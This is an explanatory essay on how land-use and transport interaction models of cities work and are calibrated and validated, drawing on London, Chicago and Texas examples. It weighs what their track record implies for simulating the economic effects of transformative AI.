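# Can integrated models anticipate how transformative AI restructures society? The evidence from land-use and transport models

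## What are integrated models, and why ask them about AI?

Integrated models are computer simulations that link several systems, such as housing, jobs and transport, so that each affects the others. Planners have used them since the 1960s to forecast how a city will change when its roads and railways change. Economists have recently begun to build them to estimate how cheap machine labour from artificial intelligence would affect output, investment and employment. These AI models are too new to have much of a track record, which is a reason to look closely first at how the city models have performed.

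### A railway and what follows from it

London's Elizabeth line, a railway that crosses the city from east to west, opened in May 2022 and shortened journeys at once. According to *Evidencing the value of the Elizabeth line*, a progress report by Transport for London, the trip from Abbey Wood in the southeast to Tottenham Court Road in the centre became 29 minutes quicker, and 1.5 million more people now live within a 45-minute commute of central London.

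Builders also responded, many of them well before the first train ran. Between 2017 and 2022, housing growth within a kilometre of a station was 14% higher in east London, and 8% higher in west London, than in the wider three-kilometre area. Transport for London's *Travel in London 2023* reports early findings that 54,725 new homes were built between 2008 and 2021, before the central section opened. The new pattern then affected traffic in turn. Londoners now make an estimated 71,000 extra trips each weekday across the whole network, according to Transport for London's *10 new Elizabeth line trains start production to support growth* (2025), and a factory in Derby has started building ten new trains.

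It is harder to say how much of this the railway caused. Some of those homes might have been built anyway, or elsewhere in London, and Transport for London (2023) conceded in a board paper that it is hard to separate the effect of one factor from everything else happening in the city.

These counts also leave out rents, for which an older railway is a better example. Steam trains raised travel speeds in London from about 6 miles an hour, by horse omnibus, to about 21. *The Making of the Modern Metropolis* (Heblich, Redding and Sturm, 2020) traces the effects. The night-time population of the City of London, the historical centre, fell from about 130,000 in 1831 to under 14,000 in 1921, while its daytime population more than doubled, as people moved out to where living was cheaper and travelled in to where wages were high. Removing the whole railway network from the paper's model lowers the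 value of London's land and buildings, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the assumptions. It is 12.5% on one set and 53.3% on another, which lets builders add floor space and lets people and firms gain from being close together.

### Why separate models miss the loop

Transport and the places where people live and work shape each other. People travel because homes, shops and workplaces are in different places, and the transport network determines how easily they can do so. That ease influences where the next household or firm settles, which in turn changes travel. *Land use–transport interaction modeling* (Acheampong and Silva, 2015) traces this idea to a 1959 study of Washington, DC, which found that trips and location decisions determine each other.

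A transport model on its own takes the future locations of homes and jobs as given, and a land-use model on its own takes travel times as given, so neither can represent the residents of new flats at Abbey Wood filling up the trains. Miller (2018), in *Integrated urban modeling*, argues that North American planners who ignore effects on land use understate both the benefits of public transport and the costs of highways, and so build too many highways. Miller is an advocate of integrated models and gives no estimate of the size of this effect.

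*A Co-Simulation Platform Coupling Land Use, Transportation, and Building Energy* (Nair, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) joins the land-use model UrbanSim to the travel model POLARIS and simulates a fee of six cents per mile driven in the Chicago region. One run lets homes and jobs respond to the fee, and the other holds them to the path they would have taken without the fee. Across seven counties, driving in 2045 falls by 2.9% when homes and jobs respond and by 2.7% when they don't. In Kendall County, on the growing edge of the region, the figures are 5.5% and 3.7%. The response matters more in particular places than in the regional total because gains in one county cancel losses in another. These figures compare two versions of the same model, so they measure the effect of the response inside the simulation, and the effect in Chicago itself may differ.

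### The vocabulary

A *land-use and transport interaction model*, or *LUTI model*, is an integrated model of where people and firms locate and how they travel, in which each affects the other. The Chicago simulation is a LUTI model, and it illustrates most of the other terms.

A *zone* is one of the areas into which a model divides its region. The Chicago model has 143,999 zones, each a census block. *Accessibility* measures how many jobs or other destinations people can reach from a place, and how easily. The Chicago model counts the jobs within a set travel cost of each block, separately for drivers and public transport users.

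Quantities that the user supplies to a model are *exogenous*, and quantities that the model calculates are *endogenous*. The same quantity can be both. In *Review of land-use/transport interaction models*, prepared for Britain's Department for Transport, Simmonds (2024) gives the example of the number of households in each zone, which is an input for the first year and an output for every later year.

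*Control totals* are the regional totals of population and jobs that a LUTI model takes as given and distributes among zones. They are the model's most consequential exogenous numbers. In the Chicago runs, the region has about 8.61 million people in 2025 and 8.82 million in 2045, whatever the policy. The model can therefore predict that a driving fee will make households move toward the centre, but not that it will make them leave the region.

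A *structural model* is based on explicit assumptions about how people and firms choose, rather than on past trends alone. In a model of Chicago, for example, simulated households choose a block based on prices, neighbours' incomes and accessibility. Extending each block's recent growth into the future is often sensible, but past growth does not show the effects of a railway that has not been built yet.

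The London study of steam trains used a *quantitative spatial model*, an economic equilibrium model of many places linked by trade or commuting. Such models are fitted to observed flows, in this case journeys to work in 1921. In equilibrium, rents and other quantities have adjusted so that supply matches demand everywhere at once. An *integrated assessment model* joins a technical or natural process to an economy. The best-known ones do this for climate change, and *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, does it for the growth of computing power.

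### Calibration and validation

The two terms that matter most for judging these models, calibration and validation, are also the easiest to confuse. *Calibration* means choosing a model's parameters so that its output agrees with data or with published estimates. For example, a modeller can't look up how strongly ten extra minutes of commuting puts a household off a neighbourhood, so they might adjust that parameter until simulated moves resemble the moves that real households made. *Validation* means comparing the model's output with observations that were not used to build or calibrate it.

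The same comparison can be either validation or calibration. Suppose a modeller starts a simulation in 2011, runs it to 2021 and finds that the number of households in each zone comes close to the 2021 census. If the parameters came from data for 2011 and earlier, that is validation, and the close fit is evidence that the model can forecast. If the modeller kept adjusting the parameters until the 2021 figures matched, it is calibration, and the close fit is mostly a result of those adjustments. A chart of the results would look identical in both cases, so a reader can only tell them apart by finding out which data the modeller used, and when.

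Both occur in the study of London's steam railways. Heblich and colleagues estimated the costs of commuting from the 1921 journeys alone, then compared the model's earlier commuting and employment with the surviving records and found good agreement. This is a real but partial check, because they also supplied the model with the actual population and land values of each period. They then estimated how much people and firms gain from clustering by requiring the model to account for the reorganisation of London that had taken place, so agreement with that reorganisation could no longer count as a test.

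In a *historical test*, modellers run a model from one past year to a later one and compare the result with what happened. Simmonds suggests testing current British models by starting from the 2011 census, setting the parameters using only evidence from 2011 or earlier, or from other studies, and running the models forward to 2021. Even this test is easier than real forecasting, because modellers enter the actual population growth and new roads, which nobody knew in 2011. A model can therefore pass and still forecast poorly if its users guess those inputs wrong.

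A fair test also compares the model with another forecast. The simplest is the *no-change forecast*, which predicts that every zone stays as it was in the starting year. Simmonds points out that in many European and North American regions, this forecast still fits reasonably well after ten years. If a zone grows from 10,000 households to 10,500, the no-change forecast misses by about 5%. A model that predicts a decline to 9,500 misses by about 10%, so it could be called 90% accurate despite getting the direction of change wrong. Simmonds concludes that models of change over time should be checked on the change they forecast.

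Few modellers have carried out such checks. Simmonds calls validation of LUTI models rary, and Miller calls the lack of it a chronic weakness, adding that many models "calibrate well" and then perform badly in use. The reason is partly beyond modellers' control, because the forecasts run for decades and consistent data over such long periods are hard to find.

### From railways to AI

*Transformative AI* means AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system able to do most paid work would presumably qualify. Its direct effect would be to make tasks cheaper. For example, it could cut the cost of handling an insurance claim from twenty dollars to two. *Second-order effects* are the consequences that follow as people and institutions adjust to the lower costs.

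If the insurer needs fewer claims handlers, wages for that work could fall, and some staff could leave the town where it has its office for other cities. Their houses would sell for less, and the town would collect less property tax and might cut a bus route. At the next election, a candidate might campaign against the insurer. Almost every step could also go the other way. If handling claims costs less, the insurer could lower its prices, gain customers and expand its office. People would like a simulation to work out the direction and size of these effects. *GATE* covers the early part of the chain, from computing power to automated tasks to output and back to investment, but it has one representative household and no towns, so it can't represent people moving away.

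The railway's effects divide in the same way. The 29 minutes saved on the trip from Abbey Wood are a direct effect, and the flats, the rents and the extra trains are second-order effects. A railway lowers the cost of travel and AI lowers the cost of doing a task, and both changes reach people through markets that adjust slowly. *Dynamics of Urban Change*, an online text on transport geography, classes networks and land use as changing very slowly, homes and workplaces slowly, and movement quickly. In the Chicago model, households respond to changes in accessibility only when they would have moved anyway, so most of them do not respond in any one year. A claims handler with a mortgage and fifteen years in the trade would probably not adapt to AI much faster.

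City modellers have already simulated a change in how people work. Nair and colleagues raised the share of people working from home on a given day from 8% to 29% by 2045. In their simulation, driving fell by 12.5%, congestion eased, outlying districts became easier to reach, and homes and jobs moved outward from the centre. This movement resulted from the model's link between travel times and location, rather than being assumed. However, the model can't represent people who work at home wanting a spare room or no longer caring how far away the office is, and its developers list such choices as future work. A model can only capture effects whose mechanisms have been built into it. Self-driving vehicles raise a similar issue. Auld, Zuniga-Garcia and colleagues (2026) conclude that studies of them should include where people choose to live and work, because those choices alter the miles driven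 in the long run.

The two fields are also worth comparing because both inform decisions with consequences decades ahead. The business case for the Elizabeth line counts costs and benefits over 60 years. A government deciding what to teach ten-year-olds now is betting on the labour market of the 2050s, whether or not it uses a model. Another reason is that LUTI models are old enough for some of their forecasts to be checked against what happened. A 2013 review that Miller cites found about 200 LUTI model systems built over some forty years, of which perhaps 20 to 40 were still in active use. Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025, and nobody can check its projections for the 2040s yet.

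Whether good predictions by LUTI models would support simulating the effects of AI is a separate question from whether bad predictions would count against it. Someone could think that success with cities proves little, because most of a city stays the same from one decade to the next, but that failure would be strong evidence against simulating AI's effects, because AI looks harder to model. Someone else could attribute the failures to patchy data and unpredictable planning decisions, and see no reason why a model of AI would have the same problems.

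## How does a land-use and transport model compute a city's future?

Most LUTI models move a city forward in steps of one to five years and repeat much the same calculations in each step. The user first enters the households, jobs and buildings in each zone in the base year, the travel times between zones, the control totals, and the roads and railways due to open. The model then calculates which zones households and firms will choose. Rents rise in the popular zones, which turns some people away, and developers build there if planning rules allow it. A transport model converts the new pattern of homes and jobs into trips, congestion and new travel times. The program recalculates each zone's accessibility, and the next step starts from the updated city.

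Few models include all of these stages in full. The model from which many others derive did not represent rents, builders or the passage of time.

### Lowry's model of Pittsburgh

Ira Lowry's 1964 model divided the Pittsburgh region into squares of one square mile. *Land-Use and Transportation Modeling II*, a textbook chapter, sets out its equations. Lowry split jobs into two kinds. Basic jobs, such as those in a steelworks, serve customers elsewhere, and the user enters how many of them each zone has. Service jobs, such as those in shops and schools, serve local residents, and the model calculates them. Write B for basic jobs, S for service jobs, E for all jobs and P for population. Then

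E = B + S,  P = f × E,  S = a × P

where f is the number of residents per job and a is the number of service jobs per resident. (Lowry used a separate a for each type of shop or service.) Solving the three equations together gives

E = B / (1 − f × a),  P = f × B / (1 − f × a)

Suppose a region has 10,000 basic jobs, two residents for every job and one service job for every five residents. The basic jobs bring 20,000 residents, who need 4,000 service workers, who bring another 8,000 residents, who need another 1,600 service workers, and so on. Each round is 40% as large as the one before, and the total comes to 16,667 jobs and 33,333 residents. If a factory with 1,000 basic jobs closes, the region loses 1,667 jobs and 3,333 people.

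The model then spreads the population across the zones. Zone j receives

Pⱼ = P × Wⱼ / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ),  with  Wⱼ = E₁ × d(c₁ⱼ) + E₂ × d(c₂ⱼ) + … + Eₙ × d(cₙⱼ)

Here cᵢⱼ is the cost of travel between zones i and j, and d is a function that falls as that cost rises. A zone close to many jobs therefore has a large W and gets many residents. A similar formula assigns more service jobs to zones that residents can reach easily or that already have many workers. But the new service workers need homes too, and some of them work in places that had few jobs before, so the program places the residents again and repeats both calculations until the results stop changing.

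As the model runs, no zone can exceed its maximum population density, no shopping centre can be smaller than a minimum size, and shops can't take more land than a zone has. Housing gets the land that industry and shops leave over.

A new road in this model lowers some travel costs and moves residents and shops toward the zones it serves. It can't change the region's population, which depends only on B, f and a. It can't raise rents either, because the model has none, and the model just stops adding people to a zone that reaches its density limit. The model computes the whole city at once from the list of basic jobs, and Simmonds records that some modellers therefore called the result an "instant metropolis".

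Later versions fixed some of these problems. Lowry had placed households by their access to jobs in general. In 1966 Garin linked each household to a particular workplace and replaced the repeated rounds of calculation with matrix algebra. *A Dynamic Model of Urban Structure* (Crecine, 1968) described a version called TOMM, which added time by letting only part of the city change in each period and split the population into social groups.

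### How households choose a zone

Lowry's formula for placing residents uses only jobs and travel costs. Nearly all current LUTI models use the *logit* formula, which can weigh commuting against rent, the size of a home and anything else the modeller can measure. It comes from the idea that each household picks the zone with the highest utility, a number that stands for how well the zone suits that household. One part of utility, V, is something the modeller can calculate. The rest is random and covers everything the modeller can't see, such as a sister who lives nearby. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular distribution, similar in shape to the normal curve, then

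share choosing zone j = exp(Vⱼ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)]

where exp is the exponential function.

Suppose 1,000 households choose between two zones, A and B, and that

V = −0.1 × commute in minutes − 0.005 × monthly rent in dollars

Dividing 0.1 by 0.005 gives 20, so a household will pay $20 more a month for a commute that is one minute shorter. Zones A and B start with the same rent, the same 30-minute commute, and 500 households each. A new road then cuts the commute from B to 20 minutes, which raises B's V by 1. If rents don't change and B has a home for everyone who wants one, B's share of households becomes 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 73%, so a net 231 households move from A to B.

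### What happens to rents

Now suppose that each zone has 500 homes and nobody can build any more. At the old rent, 731 households want to live in B, so its rent has to rise until demand falls to 500. Programs usually find the new rent by trying successive values. With $100 added to B's rent, 622 households still want to live there. With $200 added, 500 do, because the extra rent exactly offsets B's ten-minute commuting advantage, valued at $20 a minute. Some households may swap places, but there is no net movement between the zones.

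(The formula only fixes the gap between the two rents. B's could rise by $100 while A's fell by $100. The example holds A's rent where it was, so all of the $200 falls on B.)

The road and the households' tastes are the same in both cases, so the difference in forecasts comes entirely from the assumption about housing supply. With unlimited housing, the model forecasts a large movement of people, and the average household is better off by the equivalent of $124 a month. With a fixed stock, it forecasts a large increase in rent. No household is better off, because higher rents in B offset the benefit of the shorter commute, and B's landlords collect an extra $100,000 a month in total.

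Most real places lie in between. If builders in B add one home for every dollar that rent rises there, and landlords in A leave homes empty rather than cut rents, B gains about 110 households and its rent rises by about $110.

Doubling both coefficients in the example, so that households respond twice as strongly to everything, raises B's share under unlimited housing from 73% to 88%. The rent increase under a fixed stock is still $200, because it depends only on the ratio of the two coefficients.

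Working models differ on supply in this way. The Dynamic City Model, which the engineering firm Arup recently built to cover the whole UK, ignores the supply of land and floorspace. Simmonds points out that this amounts to assuming that construction or demolition always changes the amount of space by just enough to keep rents the same. Users of an older British model, DSCMOD, could choose between a fixed stock of buildings and a perfectly responsive one, and fewer people and jobs moved when the stock was fixed.

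Models that run over time can represent both situations in turn. DELTA, a package that government agencies in Britain have used widely, fixes the stock of buildings within each year, so rents rise first. Developers then compare recent rents with the cost of building, and the new floorspace arrives several years later. In the example, B would start close to the fixed-stock answer and move toward the unlimited one. If the planners had zoned no land for housing, B would stay close to the fixed-stock answer.

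The $124 comes from a quantity called the *logsum*, the natural logarithm of the denominator in the logit formula. It measures the average utility that people get from their best option, including the random part. Many LUTI models also use it to measure accessibility, with places to work or shop as the options instead of zones to live in. Average travel time is a worse measure because it can go up when transport improves, whereas the logsum never falls. If a faster road to a distant shopping centre leads people to drive further, their average trip may take longer even though they are better off.

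### Families of models

Simmonds classifies LUTI models by how they treat time and how they treat money. For example, if only a tenth of households in the two-zone example with unlimited housing consider moving each year, B has 523 households after one year and about 650 after ten, approaching 731. A model without time goes straight to 731. The treatment of money ranges from models with no prices to models in which every wage, rent and price affects both the buyer and the seller.

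| Family | Examples | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static adjustment | Dynamic City Model, DSCMOD | None; alters a forecast for a single year | None, or rents only |
| Spatial interaction | ITLUP, QUANT | None in QUANT; five-year steps in ITLUP | None |
| System dynamics | UDM, MARS | Gradual change, with no equilibrium | None in UDM; a simple rent in MARS |
| Microsimulation | UrbanSim | Yearly steps | Property prices and household incomes |
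| Martin Centre | MEPLAN, TRANUS, PECAS | Equilibrium every five years; buildings change in between | Rents and production costs |
| Multi-level dynamic | DELTA, TIGRIS | Yearly steps; only movers choose a new location | Rents and incomes |
| Urban equilibrium | RELU-TRAN, LUISA2 | Usually a single equilibrium | Prices for nearly everything |

The spatial interaction models descend directly from Lowry's model. Stephen Putman developed ITLUP in the United States in the 1970s, and users had applied its housing component more than 40 times by 1988. QUANT, from University College London, covers Great Britain in 8,436 zones and runs in a web browser, so non-modellers can test the effects of a new railway or housing estate.

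MEPLAN, TRANUS and PECAS come out of research at the University of Cambridge's Martin Centre. American models of the 1960s treated people and jobs as if they occupied land directly, and the Cambridge group added buildings. Their models keep Lowry's chain from basic jobs to households to services, and some versions extend it with a table of how much each industry buys from the others. Rents then adjust until every household and job has a place and every building is full. They affect both where people go and how much space they take. PECAS, the newest of the three, also lets a region's exports respond to prices. If congestion makes a city expensive to produce in, the city sells less to the rest of the world and its economy shrinks.

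System dynamics models, which come from the engineer Jay Forrester's work in the 1960s, describe a city as a set of stocks that grow and shrink. In UDM, the number of households in a zone changes according to three multipliers, for the age of the housing, the number of homes available and access to jobs. Each multiplier is 1 when its factor is neutral and more than 1 when the factor makes the zone attractive. In the two-zone example, a shortage of homes in B would slow its growth directly, without any change in rent. UDM's developers do not seem to have published its equations, and Simmonds could not tell how households in the model compete for scarce homes.

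DELTA clears the housing market each year, but only for the households that are moving. They respond to what has changed since they last chose a home, so a type of household that moves every seven years on average responds to the past seven years of change in rents, accessibility and surroundings. DELTA also distinguishes moves between regions, which depend most on job prospects, from moves within regions, which depend most on the availability of housing. Simmonds, who developed DELTA, finds it curious that most other models of large areas ignore this distinction.

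RELU-TRAN, which Alex Anas and colleagues built for Chicago and later applied to Paris, searches for the wages, rents and prices at which all markets clear. Each adult simultaneously decides whether to work, where and for how many hours, where to live, in what type of home and in how much space, and how much to spend in each shopping area. Firms choose their mix of labour, buildings and supplies, and landlords can leave property empty. The model assumes that people don't save and that firms can always get more capital, which is reasonable for one city in a large economy but would be questionable for a whole country.

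The families also treat jobs differently, so they would forecast different outcomes if an employer closed. In MEPLAN and TRANUS, the population follows the jobs, so the workers would leave the region. In DELTA, people of working age move in and out of employment until they fill the available jobs, so some of the workers would become unemployed. In the urban equilibrium models, wages fall until other firms hire the workers or some of them prefer not to work. These models have no involuntary unemployment, which most people would expect in the first year.

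Quantitative spatial models, such as the one of London's steam railways, closely resemble RELU-TRAN. People in them also choose a home and a workplace together, usually by the logit formula with logarithms of wages, rents and commuting costs in V. The main difference is that these models include less. A typical one has one kind of worker and few kinds of building, and it compares two equilibria, such as London with and without the railway, without describing the years in between. This simplicity lets economists prove properties of the model, such as whether it has only one equilibrium, which is difficult for a large LUTI model.

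### A year in UrbanSim

Paul Waddell and colleagues at the University of Washington began developing UrbanSim in the mid-1990s. It is the land-use half of the Chicago simulation and, according to its developers' website, is used in about 20 American cities. It keeps a record for every household and job in the region and updates those records in a fixed order each year. Simmonds describes the version for the Toronto region, which uses the following order.

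1. The program compares the year's control total for jobs in each sector with the number of jobs left from last year. If a sector is shrinking, the program deletes jobs at random wherever the sector has them, and their space falls vacant. If it is growing, the new jobs join a queue without an address.
2. The program does the same for households, using control totals by features such as size, income and the age of the head. New households go on a list of movers.
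3. A logit formula gives each existing household a probability of moving, which depends on its stage of life. Those that move join the list, and their homes fall vacant.
4. Another logit formula determines whether each mover will rent or buy.
5. The queued jobs choose locations, with a separate formula for each sector. The formulas can include the advantages of being near other firms.
6. The movers choose neighbourhoods from a random sample of those with vacant homes, at current prices. There are 24 types of household, by income, age and whether they rent or own, and each type can have its own preferences.
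7. Prices rise where demand for space is strong and fall where it is weak.
8. If vacancy rates have dropped below a threshold, developers add homes. A logit formula places them according to prices, accessibility and the character of the neighbourhood, up to the limit that zoning allows.

A separate transport model then calculates travel times for the new pattern of homes and jobs. Some transport models take days to run, so users often run them only once every few simulated years and keep the old travel times in between.

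UrbanSim makes each choice by random draw. If the formula gives a household a 73% chance of choosing B, the program in effect spins a wheel with B covering 73% of the rim. Two runs with identical inputs therefore differ slightly, so users average the results of several runs.

UrbanSim's method of setting prices is less clear. Simmonds classifies it among the models that don't search for an equilibrium, but the developers' 2021 account, which Simmonds also summarises, describes an algorithm that estimates market-clearing prices. The two descriptions probably differ because the software has changed. Earlier versions predicted a property's price from its characteristics, and at least one version combined the two methods. The difference matters when modelling a new road, because a price based on characteristics rises when accessibility improves, whether or not anyone has tried to move in.

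### What the models take as given

Control totals usually come from outside forecasts, which in Britain tend to be made by economic consultancies. Simmonds notes that these forecasts commonly assume no real change in travel conditions, while congestion gets worse in the LUTI model's own base case. Modellers can handle this mismatch by first matching the model to the forecast with transport held constant, then adding the congestion. PECAS, RELU-TRAN and some versions of DELTA let the size of the regional economy respond to transport, but they still start from an outside forecast or a supply of workers set outside the model.

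Planning policy is another input, and most models represent it crudely, treating land as either open or closed to a given kind of building. This suits American zoning better than the British system, in which officials decide case by case. Scotland's modellers have asked local authorities every two or three years since about 2003 what they expect to see built. The answers cover about the next 20 years, but a railway may take 15 or 20 years to open, and its benefits are then counted over 60 years. Some versions of DELTA therefore grant extra permissions automatically where demand is high. Simmonds reports that some fellow academics were "rather horrified", because the forecast effect of a railway then includes the simulated planners' response to it. But a forecast for 2060 that uses the plans of 2025 assumes that planners won't change them, which is probably a worse assumption.

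Technology enters the model as numbers the user supplies, such as the cost of running a car, the floorspace a worker needs, and the output an hour of labour produces. A few models, including the Paris version of RELU-TRAN, let productivity rise as firms gain better access to one another. None of the models in Simmonds's review generates a new kind of vehicle, machine or industry. If modellers expect one, they have to estimate its effects on costs and productivity and change the inputs to match.

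Preferences are the coefficients in the utility formula, and nearly all models keep them constant for the whole forecast. There are partial exceptions, such as the Scottish model, whose users recalculate how much people will pay to save time as incomes grow. But if households come to care about different things, the model keeps using the old coefficients until somebody replaces them. Suppose people in the two-zone example begin to work from home half the week, and each minute of commuting bothers them half as much. The coefficient of −0.1 should then be −0.05, and the same road raises B's share to 62% if housing is unlimited, or its rent by $100 if the housing stock is fixed.

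## How are the parameters set, and what does a good fit show?

The two-zone example used invented coefficients, −0.1 for a minute of commuting and −0.005 for a dollar of rent. In a working model, modellers have to find many such numbers. When Valsaraj, Kockelman and colleagues (2007), in *Forecasting Employment & Population in Texas*, applied the ITLUP equations to Austin, with four types of household and three kinds of job, they had to set 54 parameters.

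Modellers usually estimate the equations one at a time, then adjust the whole model until its output resembles the region, and add corrections for whatever still doesn't match.

### Estimating, adjusting and correcting

Modellers can estimate a single equation with ordinary statistics. For the household location formula, they might use a survey of recent movers that records the zone each household chose, along with rents and commutes in all the zones. A program tries different coefficients and keeps those that make the observed choices most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. Suppose movers chose between two zones with the same rent, and 73% picked the one with a commute ten minutes shorter. A coefficient of −0.05 predicts 62% and one of −0.2 predicts 88%, so the program keeps −0.1, which predicts 73%.

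UrbanSim's users estimate most of their equations in this way. Coulombel and Sturm's (2018) survey of practice, *Calibration and validation of Integrated Transportation and Land Use Models*, found that most modellers calibrate piece by piece, and that all of them calibrate the land-use and transport halves separately. The drawback is that the pieces then run under different conditions from those used to estimate them. For example, modellers estimate the location formula from real rents, but in a forecast it uses simulated rents, which include any errors from the rent equation.

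So modellers also run the whole model and adjust it. *Contributions to the calibration of integrated land use and transportation models* (Capelle, Sturm and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual routine for TRANUS. An expert changes some parameters by hand, such as how strongly each group reacts to housing prices, then reruns the model, checks the result and repeats the process, which can take months.

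Transport modellers often correct any remaining mismatch with a *K-factor*, a number that multiplies the modelled flow between two places to bring it into line with the observed one. If a model sends 1,000 commuters a day over a bridge and a survey finds 600, a K-factor of about 0.6 removes the discrepancy without explaining it. People might dislike the bridge, or the two banks might have little to do with each other. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Travel Model Validation and Reasonableness Checking Manual* (2010) acknowledges that such influences exist and often can't be measured. But it calls K-factors "a last resort", because they can produce a nearly perfect match whatever the cause of the error, and because they then stay fixed in every forecast. If the city replaces the bridge with a better one, the model will still remove 40% of the trips.

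TRANUS adds its corrections automatically, as *shadow prices*, which are imaginary additions to the price in each zone. Suppose a zone's rent is $1,000, and the model puts 600 households there but the census counted 500. The program multiplies the rent by 600/500 to get $1,200, and adds the extra $200 as a shadow price. Households in the model now respond to a rent of $1,200, so fewer choose the zone. The program repeats this step until the model's count matches the census.

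A standard TRANUS model has one shadow price for every observation it is fitted to, which is enough to hide a good deal of error elsewhere in the model. Capelle and colleagues tested how many it needs on a 38-zone model of part of North Carolina. They removed two thirds of the shadow prices for floorspace, and the model still came within 3% of the data. They concluded that the standard version is overfitted, meaning it has so much freedom that it reproduces the accidents of one year along with the lasting pattern. To guard against this, practitioners regard a TRANUS model as better if its shadow prices are small compared with its real prices, which is a more informative check than the fit itself.

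### Several answers that fit equally well

Correction factors also make it easy for quite different models to match the same data. Go back to the two zones after the road to B has opened, with unlimited housing. B's commute is ten minutes shorter than A's, rents are equal, and 731 of the 1,000 households live in B. A modeller who has data only for this year could calibrate the model in any of these ways, among others:

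| Commuting coefficient | K-factor for B | Households in B now | Households in B if a second road gives A the same commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | 731 | 500 |
| −0.05 | 1.65 | 731 | 622 |
| 0 | 2.72 | 731 | 731 |

All three versions fit the current data perfectly, so those data can't show which is right. With a coefficient of −0.1, the shorter commute accounts for all of B's popularity, and a road to A would bring 231 households back. With a coefficient of zero, people like B for some unknown reason, and the road to A would bring none back. An older census could show which version is right, because each zone had 500 households before the first road opened, and only the version with −0.1 reproduces that. Even then, the modeller has to assume that B didn't change in some other way in the meantime, for example by gaining a good school.

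A study in Texas had a similar result. The highway administration offers planners a free program called TELUM, which uses the ITLUP equations. Valsaraj and colleagues could not reproduce the parameters it produced, so they wrote their own program for the same equations. The two programs gave different parameters, and their forecasts for 2005 to 2030 differed substantially in Austin. In Waco the household forecasts differed but the job forecasts were similar.

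One likely reason for the gap is that a calibration program adjusts the parameters step by step and stops when no small change improves the fit, even if very different parameters would fit better. The new program started from several different points and found parameters that fitted slightly better than TELUM's. Undocumented differences between the programs may also explain part of the gap. A planner with only one of the programs would have completed the calibration and produced a forecast without any sign that a different forecast was possible.

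Often no single set of parameters fits best. *Multi-objective optimisation framework for calibration of Cellular Automata land-use models* (2018) calibrated a land-use model of the Randstad, the urban belt in the west of the Netherlands, to put each land use in the right place and to get the overall pattern of the landscape right. The search produced 77 sets of parameters, each a best available compromise between these two goals, and the modellers used their knowledge to assess a selection of them. Some UrbanSim users instead use Bayesian statistics to keep many plausible sets and run the forecast with each.

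### Seven places to get a parameter

If one region's data from one year can't determine the parameters, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. Simmonds ranks the possible sources in seven levels by how far the evidence is from the region being modelled.

1. Analyse local data specially for the model. The developers of TIGRIS, a Dutch model, estimated which households move, and where they go, from a national housing survey of 2002.
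2. Analyse data from another region, or data produced by a simulation. Scotland's DELTA model takes the yearly chance that a household changes type, for example by having children, from a separate simulation of how households form.
3. Match published figures. A modeller can adjust the model until its households spend the same share of their income on housing as a government survey reports.
4. Copy someone else's coefficients. The Scottish model reuses those of the British transport department's model of car ownership.
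5. Reproduce a response that someone else has measured. The Scottish model has no equation linking rent directly to accessibility. Its developers set it up so that an improvement in accessibility, working through demand, raised rents by as much as a study of property prices had found.
6. Reproduce a response that a study implies but doesn't report. Suppose a study finds that office rents fall by 4% with each kilometre from the centre, and the model's own measure of accessibility falls by 8%. The modeller then adjusts firms' choices until 1% more accessibility adds about half a percent to rents.
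7. Use well-known regularities and professional judgement. A modeller who has no figures on how much shops gain from being near each other might choose a value that makes them cluster about as much as they do in most towns.

Modellers also use judgement at the other levels. Even when they estimate an equation from excellent local data, they may have to decide whether to keep a coefficient that is important in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

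### Are borrowed estimates better than local ones?

Simmonds disputes the common assumption that level 1 is ideal. He argues that research covering many places over many years is a better guide to how a region's people will behave decades from now than a survey of that region, unless those people are permanently unusual. Local data would be better if they were reliable, covered a wide range of circumstances and included comparable areas that a new road did not affect, but such data hardly ever exist. He concludes that modellers shouldn't prefer simple models just because they are easier to estimate locally. This conclusion favours his own model, DELTA, which is particularly hard to estimate that way.

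He also describes a case in which local estimation succeeded but the model could not be used for forecasting. A team working on a major European city assembled an expensive and very detailed data set, and got a close fit with plausible coefficients. But the equations included variables that were bound to change, and the team had no means of forecasting them.

The two-zone example supports part of the argument. A single snapshot of two zones could not separate the pull of a short commute from an unexplained preference for B, but a study of fifty towns, only some of which gained a road, could have. Borrowing parameters also leaves the local data free for validation, an advantage that Simmonds doesn't stress.

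Pozoukidou, who applied TELUM to a county in Vermont, objects that the same kind of household or employer may choose locations differently in different regions, so modellers have to estimate coefficients separately for each region. She doesn't test this claim. Better evidence comes from the Texas study, which ran the same equations for Austin twice, once with large districts and once with small zones. When added up to districts, the small-zone forecast put low-income households in completely different places from the district forecast. If coefficients depend this much on how a modeller draws the zones, copying them from a model with other zones (level 4) is risky. Matching a measured response (levels 5 and 6) is safer, because the modeller adjusts the new model's coefficients until it reproduces that response.

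But matching a response may not be enough to determine the parameters either. In the two-zone example, if the housing stock is fixed, the rent increase depends only on the ratio of the two coefficients. A modeller who matched that increase still couldn't tell how many households would move to B if its planners later allowed unlimited building. To predict that, the modeller would also need a study of how many people move.

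Simmonds seems right about slow, general responses such as the effect of accessibility on rents, but is less convincing about raw coefficients. His case rests on reasoning, not on a direct test, which would run one model forward from a past year with local parameters, then again with borrowed ones, and see which came closer to what actually happened. Developers of models of AI and the economy face the same choice between local and borrowed parameters, with far fewer relevant studies to borrow from.

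### Models richer than their data

All of this assumes that evidence for each parameter exists. Batty and Torrens (2001), in *Modelling complexity*, discuss models for which it doesn't. They start from the traditional rules that a model should assume no more than it needs to and that modellers should test it on data they did not use to build it. A model that predicts trips from distance can satisfy both rules, but one that represents how farmland becomes a suburb has much more trouble. Someone buys the land, combines it with neighbouring plots, leaves it idle or rents it out as a car park, and eventually builds. Each step needs its own assumptions, but hardly anybody records the steps, and the available data mostly show whether a plot has buildings on it.

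Batty and Torrens illustrate the problem with a simulation of the Chicago region from 1800 to 2000. Settlement spreads from a handful of starting points under seven rules, for example that growth stays compact, people prefer to be near roads, and sites lose their appeal as they age. Census data determine how much land develops in each period. The resulting map looks plausible, though it has too much sprawl. But minor changes to the rules alter it considerably, and they count 5,040 possible models from the seven rules alone. They have only a map of built-up land to test these models against, so many of them could probably fit it about equally well.

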